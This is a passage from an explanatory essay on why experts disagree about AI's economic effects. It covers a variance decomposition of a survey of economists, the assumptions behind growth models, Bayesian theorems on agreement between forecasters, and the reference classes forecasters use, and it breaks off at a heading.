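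Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, disagree about AI. Both expect 6% economic growth if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, but Ana gives rapid progress a 60% chance and Ben gives it 20%. Now suppose they disagree about the economy instead. Both give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but Ana thinks rapid progress would bring 8% growth and Ben thinks 4%. In both cases Ana's forecasts average 4.4% and Ben's average 2.8%, so a reader couldn't tell from the averages alone whether they disagree about AI or about the economy.

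The four parts do show whether the dispute is about AI or about the economy. Suppose each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario has a variance of 1, so the first part is 1. If Ana and Ben disagree only about AI, their forecasts within each scenario are identical, and the second part is zero. The other two parts both use the squared difference between the scenarios' averages, 6% and 2%, which is 4² = 16. For the third part, each person's probability of rapid progress is multiplied by the probability that it doesn't happen. This gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for Ana and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for Ben. The average is 0.20, so the third part is 16 × 0.20 = 3.2. The fourth part is 16 times the variance of their two probabilities of rapid progress. Each probability is 0.2 from the mean, so the variance is 0.04 and the fourth part is 0.64.

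If they disagree about the economy, their probabilities are equal, so the fourth part is zero. Their forecasts for rapid progress, 8% and 4%, are each 2 points from the mean, so the variance is 4. Progress is rapid in only 40% of cases, so the second part is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The third part is 16 × 0.24 = 3.84.

| Part of the variance | If they disagree about AI | If they disagree about the economy |
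|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inside a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement inside a scenario | 0 | 1.60 |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.20 | 3.84 |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.64 | 0 |
| Total | 4.84 | 6.44 |

If Cunningham is right, economists should disagree a lot about which scenario will happen and only a little about what would happen within each scenario. Their answers show the reverse. The columns are in the same order as the rows above, and the figures are rounded.

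| Economists' forecasts | Uncertainty inside a scenario | Disagreement inside a scenario | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

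Economists' disagreement about growth in 2030 within a given scenario is about fifty times as large as their disagreement over which scenario will happen. But both are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty. Learning that rapid progress would not happen would lower the standard deviation of their growth forecasts only from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points, and learning that it would happen would raise it to 1.98.

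The economists disagree much more about labour-force participation in 2050. Their combined forecasts for a scenario of rapid AI progress run from about 45% at the 10th percentile, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce, to about 65% at the 90th, slightly above today's rate. Economists who share a view of AI disagree about how fast firms will adopt it and whether new jobs will replace the ones it eliminates. The AI experts are even more divided, with disagreement within scenarios accounting for 61.7% of the variance in their forecasts.

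The 0.3% figure for growth, however, depends partly on how much the economists expected rapid progress to raise growth. As with Ana and Ben, it comes from multiplying the variance of people's probabilities by the squared gap between the scenarios. Half of the economists gave rapid progress a chance between 6.7% and 20%, and they typically expected it to add about one percentage point to growth. The spread and the gap are both small, so the product is tiny. If they had expected rapid progress to bring 20% growth, the same spread of probabilities would have produced a variance roughly 300 times as large.

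So economists' doubts about AI's economic effects are one reason their disagreement about AI hardly shows up in the growth figures. Cunningham assumes that AI able to do everything people do would transform growth. If he is right, the probability of such AI matters a great deal. Most of the surveyed economists don't share that assumption, so their dispute with him is largely about economics.

### How far to trust the split

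Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each scenario bundles several abilities. Two people who assume rapid progress might imagine equally capable software but very different robots, and their disagreement about robots would then be counted as disagreement about the economy. The written explanations suggest that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, so the researchers think the effect is limited.

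The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because economists gave ranges only for their overall forecasts and for rapid progress. Yet their biggest disagreement about AI is over how likely slow progress is. A quarter put the chance at 16.8% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. Merging the scenarios hides this disagreement but probably doesn't change the conclusion. The median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so by a rough calculation, separating the two would move only one or two of the 16.1 percentage points from the economy to AI.

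The figures for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only at the end of 2030. Someone who expects slow progress until 2030 and a breakthrough in 2035 will forecast a very different 2050 from someone who expects progress to stay slow. The calculation counts this difference, too, as disagreement about the economy. Most of the 39.7% for labour-force participation comes from the merged slow and moderate scenarios, where the biggest advances in AI could still come after 2030. Cunningham's thesis may therefore be more accurate for 2050 than the table suggests.

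Some people contradicted themselves. An economist might give a very narrow overall range for growth, but also give rapid AI progress a high probability and forecast a very different growth rate if it happens. No forecast for the remaining scenarios can make these answers consistent. Karger and colleagues dropped such answers, which made up 11% to 21% of the economists' answers depending on the question. A high probability of rapid progress makes such contradictions more likely, so the calculation may have excluded some of the people with the boldest views of AI.

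Few people with extreme views took part. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 121 were in the final sample. They also capped growth forecasts at 10% when measuring the spread, so a forecast of 30% counted as 10%. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes its 69 economists as "leading", but only two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The economists who took part were also younger and less cited than the invited economists as a group. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn everyone's forecasts towards past growth rates.

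A second sample offers some support for the main result. In February 2026, LEAP's panellists answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist among them gave rapid AI progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the original study, but was no more optimistic about the economy, forecasting growth of 2.5% up to 2030.

In LEAP, disagreement between experts made up about half of the variance that Murphy and colleagues measured, compared with about 16% in the forecasts of growth in 2030. A different mix of experts can't explain this difference, because disagreement was just as small among Karger and colleagues' AI experts.

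The difference between the questions is a better explanation. Everyone who forecasts US growth starts from the same decades of statistics, so their forecasts are similar. Their ranges are wide because everyone knows that a recession could upset the forecast whatever happens with AI. Murphy and colleagues asked about newer things, such as the share of ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2030. People have little history to go on for these questions, so they start from different assumptions. On the ride-hailing question, disagreement made up 47% of the experts' variance and 66% of the public's. Across LEAP's questions, uncertainty within each person accounted for only 37% of the public's variance, a smaller share than for experts. Forecasts of labour-force participation in 2050 are closer to LEAP's pattern, probably because past decades are a poor guide to participation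 that far ahead.

### Acemoglu's estimate, one input at a time

Published growth models make it easier to separate assumptions about AI from assumptions about the economy, because economists have to write down every assumption when they build one. Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, treats the economy as a collection of tasks. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

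Acemoglu uses an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of US tasks. He assumes firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI changes 4.6% of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23). It saves 27% of labour costs on these tasks, which would be a productivity gain of 1.24% (0.046 × 0.27) if labour were the only cost. Acemoglu's final figure implies that labour is about 57% of the cost, which lowers the gain to 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder ones, he puts the gain below 0.53%.

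The 40% figures for exposed tasks and labour savings come from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, another of the forecasts Cunningham collected. In that model, labour savings start at about 25% and take several decades to reach 40%.

| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.71% | 0.07 points |
| AI can affect 40% of tasks, instead of 20% | 1.42% | 0.14 points |
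| AI saves 40% of labour costs, instead of 27% | 1.05% | 0.10 points |
| Firms automate every task AI can affect, instead of 23% | 3.08% | 0.31 points |
| All three changes | 9.12% | 0.91 points |

So two economists could use the same formula and get estimates that differ more than tenfold. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's method but read the evidence on each input differently, and got a median of 0.68 points a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* likewise begins its account of the dispute with which jobs AI can automate.

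This supports Cunningham less than it seems to, because only the share of tasks AI can affect is mainly about AI. The share of those tasks that firms automate, 23%, also depends on prices, investment and management, and raising it to 100% makes the biggest difference in the table.

No inputs to this formula would produce a forecast of 18% or 30% growth a year. Even if AI could do every task in the economy, firms used it for all of them, and labour costs vanished, the formula would give a gain of only 57%, or about 4.6% a year for ten years. Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, so it would be unreliable long before that point. In this model, AI makes existing work cheaper once, and the extra growth stops when firms have made all the savings.

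### When AI does the research

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's overall economic impact but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, above all through research and development. Making discoveries cheaper can raise growth year after year, while automating a task like invoice processing only lowers the cost of that task. The omission is easier to defend over ten years than over thirty, because discoveries take time to reach the rest of the economy.

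The highest forecasts come from models in which AI automates research as well as production. Today, a richer country can pay for more laboratories, but it can't quickly produce more scientists. If computers can do scientists' work, the country can expand research by buying more computers. The extra research improves technology and raises output, which pays for still more computers, so growth accelerates.

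Economists call the result explosive growth, in which each doubling of the economy takes less time than the last. At a steady 3.5% a year, by comparison, an economy doubles about every 20 years. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on, any number of doublings fits within 40 years, so output in the model becomes infinite by year 40. In reality, scarce land, energy or minerals would stop the process, so the models are better read as forecasts of a period of very fast growth than of where it ends. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues summarise, give explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

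AI that replaces workers could have dramatic effects even without better technology. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) starts with 100 million AI workers, each as productive as a person, and assumes that their number doubles every year. They soon outnumber people, and the effective workforce then roughly doubles each year too. In a standard model in which labour receives two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. (Cunningham's draft gives a rise of one-third, which is too low for a full doubling.) Higher output pays for more machines and buildings, and once these also double each year, so does the economy. The figure of 100 million is roughly the number of advanced AI chips Cunningham expects to exist by 2030, so the calculation relies on a bold assumption about AI, that one chip can do the work of one person.

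Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which AI can do all work within 20 years. Growth reaches 18% a year, and wages first rise and then fall by about 85% because people end up competing with plentiful machines. If the model instead puts no limit on how complex human tasks can be, AI never finishes automating them and the economy continues much as it does now. The economics is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on an assumption about AI, as Cunningham's thesis would predict.

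Epoch AI's model, GATE, produces growth of 30% a year by 2035 with its default settings. It also implies that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was about $25 trillion, far more than investors spent, which suggests that the model leaves out much of what holds real investors back. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years.

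AGI need not make growth explosive. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) assess a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AGI makes growth depend on computing power instead of human labour. Growth in that model can continue even as the population shrinks, but it doesn't accelerate without limit.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Most of the difference between these models and the surveyed economists' views is over whether bottlenecks will hold the economy back. A bottleneck is a necessary step that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose that half of the work needed to build a house is design and paperwork and the other half is construction. If AI does the first half instantly and for free, and the people who used to do it become builders, the industry can build at most twice as many houses, however good the design software becomes.

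If AI does 90% of the work, output can rise tenfold, and if it does 99%, a hundredfold. Spread over 20 years, a tenfold rise is growth of 12% a year, compared with 3.5% for a doubling. Much of the argument is therefore about the last tenth of the work, which may include laying pipes, caring for patients, running physical experiments and taking legal responsibility. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the related point in 2019 that AI could automate more and more tasks while growth stays ordinary, as long as the remaining tasks are essential and hard to replace.

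A bottleneck can be hard to classify as a fact about AI or about the economy. Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can do, including physical tasks through a robot. By that definition, AGI hasn't arrived if production still has to wait for people to do something AI can't. He suspects that economists who forecast modest growth "with AGI" are really forecasting that AGI is a long way off.

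Meeting the definition would not remove every bottleneck. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that even if robots improve as fast as AI models, manufacturing them in large numbers could take much longer. A single robot that can do any plumber's job would satisfy the definition, but replacing America's plumbers would still require factories, metals and time.

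The effect of slow adoption also depends on how fast AI improves. Cunningham considers a pessimistic case in which the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap each year between what it produces and what it could produce. At that rate, half of a fixed gap would remain after 20 years. But if potential output doubles every year, the gap soon becomes so large that closing 3.5% of it raises output substantially. Output would be about 4% higher after one year, 38% higher after three, and nearly three times its starting level after five. If potential output rose by only 5% a year, output would grow by less than 3% in total over those five years. The economists who cite electricity may therefore be right that adoption will be slow but wrong about how much this will limit growth.

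Cunningham's calculation is weakest in assuming that the speed of adoption grows in proportion to the gap between current and possible output. It requires firms to install new technology far faster when output could be 32 times as high than they did when it could be twice as high. Power stations, planning decisions and staff training may not speed up that much. If they take as long as they do now, past adoption speeds are a better guide than his formula. This is a dispute about economics, and "AI as Normal Technology" disagrees with forecasts of rapid change on the same point.

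Regulation could slow growth too. In a forecast for Europe by economists at the International Monetary Fund, rules on AI safety, data and professional qualifications reduce AI's productivity gains by more than 30%. That would matter a lot to an economy gaining 0.2% a year. An economy that could double every year would still grow extraordinarily fast if rules cut its gains by a third, and Cunningham adds that people would have a huge incentive to get around the rules. He also doesn't think a preference for human teachers or therapists would hold back growth overall. It would keep some people in work while the output of everything else kept rising.

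Some economists have told Cunningham that their forecasts are modest partly because AGI could damage the economy as well as help it, so the good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. He replies that their ranges should then extend much lower, but they don't. For growth up to 2030, the median economist's 10th percentile is 1.2% if progress is rapid and 1.0% overall, so economists think rapid progress would make even a bad outcome slightly better. This is his strongest point against the survey, because it uses the economists' own numbers. Either they don't take the risk of a collapse very seriously, or they didn't include it in their answers.

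*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* argues that the mathematics in economic papers is usually right, but that sufficiently advanced AI may break assumptions that make sense in a human economy. Treating AI as additional labour, for example, assumes that people will still own the machines and that their property rights will hold. This doubt applies to Cunningham as much as to the economists he criticises.

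## Why shared evidence need not produce agreement

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed had access to the same growth statistics and research, and they still disagreed. Whether careful people with the same evidence ought to agree is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on what they believed beforehand and how they interpret the evidence. The economists' disagreement therefore does not necessarily mean that some of them were careless or stubborn.

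The mathematics describes ideal reasoners, called Bayesians, who always update their odds by the likelihood ratio. The probability they end up with is their posterior. If Bayesians can disagree in some situation, real people can disagree in it without anyone having made a mistake.

### People who start from the same prior

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have quite different information and neither knows what the other's is.

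Both conditions are stronger than they sound. To have the same prior, the two people must give the same probability to every possible state of the world, including what each of them will find out. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If the two people trust each other, telling each other their posteriors makes those posteriors common knowledge.

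A small example, which Aumann gives in abstract form, shows why two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and Maya and Tom estimate the chance that it is 1 or 4. Maya learns whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Tom learns only whether it is 4. Each knows what kind of hint the other gets.

Suppose the number is 1. Maya hears "low", so she is left with 1 and 2 and puts the chance at 50%. Tom hears "not 4", so he is left with 1, 2 and 3 and puts it at one in three. Each can work out the other's figure. Maya knows the number is low, so she knows Tom heard "not 4". Tom knows Maya is at 50% whichever hint she heard. They still disagree because Tom's figure is not common knowledge. As far as Tom knows, the number could be 3, in which case Maya would have heard "high" and couldn't tell whether he was at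 one in three or certain.

They now announce their estimates in turn. Maya says 50%, and Tom learns nothing from it. Tom says one in three, so both know, and know that the other knows, that the number isn't 4. If it were 3, Maya would know it and drop to 0%. Instead she says 50% again, so Tom can rule out 3. That leaves 1 and 2, and he moves to 50% as well.

The proof of the theorem starts with all the possibilities that remain open given what is common knowledge. Maya's possible hints divide these possibilities into groups. If her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, so it is also the probability of the event across all the groups together. The same reasoning applies to Tom. Because Maya and Tom have the same prior, they assign the event the same probability across all these possibilities, so their posteriors must be equal.

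In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that people with the same prior who keep announcing their posteriors, as Maya and Tom did, always reach agreement in a finite number of steps, provided that each person's information can take only finitely many forms. They also constructed examples, for any number of rounds, in which two people repeat the same conflicting figures until the last round and then agree. This can happen because people can learn from each other's unchanged figures, as Tom did when Maya said "50%" a second time.

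The same two economists proved in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, unless someone claims complete certainty and the other person doesn't immediately accept it. In one example, two people each say 25% twice and then both jump to 75%. So an observer with only a transcript of a deadlocked argument can't conclude that either side is irrational.

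Agreement also doesn't mean that people have used everything they know. If Maya and Tom each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the chance that the coins match, both will say 50% however often they compare estimates, even though they could settle the question by showing each other the coins. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. This one depends on the coins being exactly fair, because if both were slightly biased, each person's estimate would reveal how their own coin had landed.

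*The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that two people with the same prior can reach approximate agreement in a limited number of messages, and that the limit is the same however much they know. Aaronson had suspected that agreement might take impossibly long if each person knew a great deal. In his proof, the two people take turns announcing their estimates. Within 1/(δε²) messages, they reach a point where their estimates are within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To have a 75% chance of agreeing to within 25 percentage points, they need at most 64 messages. For a 90% chance of agreeing to within 10 points, they need at most 1,000.

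Exchanging estimates works because disagreement makes each announcement informative. If two people have at least a δ chance of differing by more than ε, the next announcement should shift the listener's estimate. Aaronson shows that each such message raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². Since that average can't exceed 1, the disagreement can't outlast 1/(δε²) messages. The calculations are a bigger obstacle than the number of messages. Aaronson has a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate the conversation, but it is far too slow to use in practice.

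*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends these results to people who reveal only what they would do, not what they believe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that Aaronson's result does not establish when the estimate people agree on is also roughly correct.

In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If they have the same prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to be 90%, on average, after he hears hers. Few people expect that when they start an argument. Neither how much people talk nor how much they know explains why real arguments differ from the theory, so Aaronson concluded that the assumption of a shared prior should be re-examined.

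Aumann had doubts about that assumption too. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly about probabilities, which might be evidence that their priors differ. But he didn't think this was conclusive, because each might suspect the other of a systematic bias, such as ignoring unwelcome information.

### The same evidence and different priors

If two people have different priors but accept the same likelihood ratios, every piece of evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same number. The ratio between their odds therefore never changes.

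Suppose one person initially puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%, the median estimates of Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups. Their odds are about 0.0012 and 0.25, a difference of about 208-fold. The table shows their estimates after they see the same evidence, depending on how strongly it points to a catastrophe.

| Likelihood ratio | Starts at 0.12% | Starts at 20% | Gap in percentage points |
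|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (evidence against) | 0.01% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71.4% | 70.2 |
| 100 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85.4 |
| 1,000 | 54.6% | 99.6% | 45.0 |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 |

The second person's odds remain 208 times the first person's in every row, but the gap between their forecasts in percentage points more than quadruples before it shrinks. It peaks at about 87 points, when the likelihood ratio is about 58, and returns to its original size only when the ratio reaches about 3,300. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap from the start.

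A widening gap is therefore weak evidence that two people are interpreting the facts differently, or that either is being unreasonable. Someone who saw these two people move from 20 points apart to 85 might think they had become polarised, when both had moved in the same direction and by the same factor. A narrowing gap is just as easy to misread, because good news can take both forecasts close to zero without either person persuading the other.

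The odds are a better guide. Suppose the two forecasts move to 1% and 60%. The gap has roughly tripled, to 59 points, but the sceptic's odds have risen more than eightfold and the other person's only sixfold, so the sceptic has treated the evidence as slightly stronger. The same check works for the medians of two groups, but not for their averages. If everyone in a group multiplies their odds by the same number, their order doesn't change, so the median member stays the same.

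A likelihood ratio of 10,000 is easier to reach than it sounds, because four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of ten each are enough. Four reports of the same experiment are not independent, so they count as only one piece.

### When opinions merge

Strong enough evidence brought even these two people close to agreement. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains a much more general result, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962.

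If two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, each can be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will converge. Blackwell and Dubins define convergence to mean that the largest difference between the two people's probabilities for any future event falls to zero. If one person rules out things that the other allows, but not the reverse, only the person with the narrower beliefs can be certain that the forecasts will converge.

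In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic thinks a coin has an 11% chance of landing heads on the next toss, and an optimist thinks the chance is 89%. The coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. They still differ by 23 points on some other questions, such as whether heads will make up more than 64% of all later tosses, but the largest difference was 99 points at the start. (Strictly, merging for a coin with one fixed bias follows from a related theorem, because both people gave zero probability to a bias of exactly 65%.)

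The condition about zero probabilities is easy to violate. Suppose one person is certain that the coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time, and another is certain that it's 70%. Either could explain any finite run of tosses as luck, so neither ever sees anything they thought impossible. But each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency the other is certain of, and the distance between their forecasts stays at its maximum forever.

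Even when the condition holds, the theorem puts no limit on how long forecasts take to merge, so a one-time event may happen long before people's forecasts of it have merged. The theorem also concerns forecasts of what people will observe, and people who agree on those forecasts can still disagree about what the observations mean.

### Doubt about what the evidence means

The calculation with 0.12% and 20% assumed that both people accept the same likelihood ratios. If they don't, the same evidence can push them in opposite directions. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the philosophers Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence drives two people further apart in this way exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower forecast and above 1 for the person with the higher one.

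Their example is an election in which each of two parties chooses between two candidates. One polling expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and another gives it 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first party has nominated the candidate the first expert considered the weakest of the four and the second expert considered the strongest. The experts' forecasts for that party move to 33% and 67%. The primary results had a likelihood ratio of 0.7 for the first expert and about 1.4 for the second, and neither expert reasoned badly.

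Psychologists observed something similar in a 1979 study that Nielsen and Stewart describe. People who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting research, and each side became more convinced of its view. In 1982 the psychologists Ross and Anderson wrote that no sensible rule for learning from evidence could produce this behaviour. Nielsen and Stewart's result shows that the behaviour alone can't prove the participants were irrational, though they may have been.

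It might seem that people would eventually learn how to interpret the evidence as well. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that they may not, even if they see unlimited data and have only slight doubts about what it means. (Acemoglu is the economist who made the very low forecast of AI's effect on growth.)

An example with invented numbers follows their reasoning. Maya and Tom disagree about whether today's methods can produce AI that does most office work. Maya thinks there is a two in three chance that they can, and Tom thinks there is a one in three chance. The two of them go through thousands of comparisons between a new AI model and its predecessor, noting each time whether the score on a benchmark rose. They have slightly different ideas of what to expect:

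| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores that rise if the methods are good enough | 79% to 81% | 74% to 76% |
| Share that rise if they aren't | 19% to 21% | 24% to 26% |
| Chance that the benchmarks are uninformative | 1% | 1% |

If the benchmarks are uninformative, any share of rising scores is equally likely whether or not the methods are good enough.

In the first 20 comparisons, 16 scores rise. Maya and Tom both take this as strong evidence for the methods, because 20 results are too few to distinguish 80% from 75%. Maya becomes 99.9% confident in the methods and Tom 99.5%, so they seem to have settled the question.

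After thousands more comparisons, the share is still 80%. For Maya, this is almost 5,000 times as likely if the methods are good enough as if they aren't, so she is now practically certain that they are. But Tom now has too many results to put the difference between 80% and 75% down to luck, and the share doesn't fit either of his ranges. His only remaining explanation is that the benchmarks are uninformative, which he had given a 1% chance, so he goes back to a one in three chance that the methods are good enough.

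More results won't bring Tom and Maya to agree. Both know that 80% of scores rise and give an 80% chance that the next one will. Their forecasts of the scores have merged, as in Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, but they disagree about the methods more than they did at the start. If 75% of the scores had risen, Tom would have become certain and Maya would have returned to a probability of two in three. So before seeing any results, each could be almost sure of learning the truth and almost as sure that the other would not.

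Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which the kind of reasoning behind Tom's change of mind is sensible. If weapons inspectors find nuclear residue at one site, that is good evidence that a country has a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if they find it everywhere they look, they should start to suspect that their instruments are faulty.

Whether slight doubts have such a large effect depends on how people treat surprising results. Tom's ranges have sharp edges, so he treats a share of 80% as no closer to 75% than to 25%. If his expectations had followed a narrow bell curve around each figure, 80% would have been overwhelming evidence for the methods, and he would have ended up agreeing with Maya. Acemoglu and colleagues find that disagreement can last when the probability of a result falls slowly as it gets further from what people expect,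 but disappears when the probability falls as fast as in a bell curve. Lasting disagreement is therefore possible but not inevitable. It is hard to tell which case applies to a real dispute, because few people could describe their doubts so precisely.

### Where priors come from

Maya and Tom's expectations about benchmarks are also part of their priors. Aaronson points out that a complete prior includes probabilities for every way of weighing the evidence, so people who shared a complete prior would have no lasting disagreements about interpretation either. The remaining question is whether rational people can have different priors.

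Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Morris (1995) asks why economists accept this so readily. In the standard theory of rational choice, each person has their own probabilities and preferences. Economists treat preferences as personal and don't ask anyone to justify them, but they usually assume that everyone has the same prior probabilities.

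In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson argues that differing priors need their own justification. People get their priors from sources such as their genes or culture, and they have beliefs about how those sources shape priors. He argues that these beliefs limit which priors a person can consistently hold.

He asks people to imagine that they don't yet know which prior they will get. They have a "pre-prior", which covers both what the world is like and who will receive which prior. Hanson then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality. When people learn which priors everyone has received, their pre-prior should lead them to the same probabilities as the prior they were given. For two people, the condition for the first is:

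q₁(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here q₁ is the first person's pre-prior, p₁ and p₂ are the two people's priors, and E is any event. Because p₂ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the first person must believe that her own prior is informative about E and that, once she knows it, the second person's prior adds no information. If she thinks E would be just as likely had they received each other's priors, the condition implies that the two priors give E the same probability.

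Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have seen the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite, and who attribute the disagreement to their priors. Each must then believe that their own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only if a smaller universe really were more likely, and that the other's prior has no such connection to the facts. Neither can say that they were simply born with different temperaments, because genes for optimism, if they exist, are inherited at random, and the size of the universe has no influence on who gets them.

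Hanson's later essay *Rationality Requires Common Priors* makes the point more simply. If you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to change it back. But a prior that came from a genetic lottery is not obviously better than the altered one. People who keep a prior that differs from other people's are in effect claiming that theirs had a special origin.

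*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses the main reply to Hanson, which comes from Wei Dai. In Wei Dai's example, a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. To satisfy Hanson's condition, the robot would have to believe that the programmer's flip was connected with how other coins land, but it knows there was no connection. The robot therefore fails the condition without breaking any law of probability. Wei Dai also complains that Hanson doesn't explain what the robot should do about this failure.

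Hanson answered that he was only adding one requirement for rationality, and that nobody should expect a complete recipe for it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* agrees with him that something is wrong with the robot's position, but raises a deeper difficulty. No real person has ever had a pre-prior, so it is unclear why anyone should have to be consistent with one. The essay also describes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that all reasoning has to start somewhere, and that because every prior comes from an imperfect process, learning that yours did is not enough reason to give it up.

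These replies weaken Hanson's claim that rationality requires a common prior, but much of his challenge remains. Two people can't comfortably say that they differ only by an accident of birth and then each treat their own forecast as the better one. Some will answer that their prior isn't an accident, because they had better training or more relevant experience. Hanson would count what they learned from it as information, not as part of their prior. If he is right, they can try to explain that information to the other person, who may then have a reason to change their mind.

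## The assumptions that separate the main camps

Most people who forecast the effects of AI begin by comparing it with something that has already happened. They choose a set of past cases, called a reference class, and start from what usually happened in it. Suppose someone wants to know whether a new bookshop in a university town will last five years. If 50% of all new shops last that long, 30% of new bookshops do, and 70% of new shops in university towns do, her starting forecast could be any of the three. Figures for bookshops in university towns would be better, but a narrower class contains fewer cases. There are no past cases of advanced AI, so forecasters have to choose a looser comparison, and that choice determines much of their starting forecast.

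### Electricity, a new species or a researcher

People who compare AI with electricity or the internet expect it to spread over decades. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did little for factory productivity for about 40 years. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and gained much more once they rebuilt their factories around electricity. Several technologies of this kind are well documented, but none of them could do research or run a company.

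Comparing AI to the arrival of a more capable species gives a darker forecast. After modern humans spread around the world, the Neanderthals and many of the largest land animals died out. A forecaster who starts from these cases expects AI to displace humans and is mainly unsure how soon. But there are few such cases, and in none of them did the earlier species design the newcomer, train it and sell access to it.

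AI can also contribute to its own research. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses whether AI could rapidly make itself smarter by improving its algorithms, without new chips or data centres. In a simple model, AI does all the research, so doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research done each month. If efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research done so far doubles, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

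| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Next three doublings, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 24, 48 and 96 months |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2 | 71% as long | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |

Progress accelerates until something else stops it if r is above 1, but slows down if r is below 1, even though AI does all the work. A modest disagreement about r can therefore lead to opposite forecasts. One reason r might be low is that some of the best ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), work well only at large scale, so automated researchers who could run only small experiments might miss them.

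Forecasters can also combine these reference classes, weighting each by how likely they think it is to fit. Suppose two people agree that an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast progress driven by AI research on AI) has a 2% chance of starting before 2029 if AI behaves like electricity and a 60% chance if it behaves like a researcher. One thinks the researcher comparison has a 30% chance of being right, and the other thinks 85%. Their overall forecasts are 19% and 51%, although they disagree only about how likely each comparison is to fit.

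### "AI 2027"

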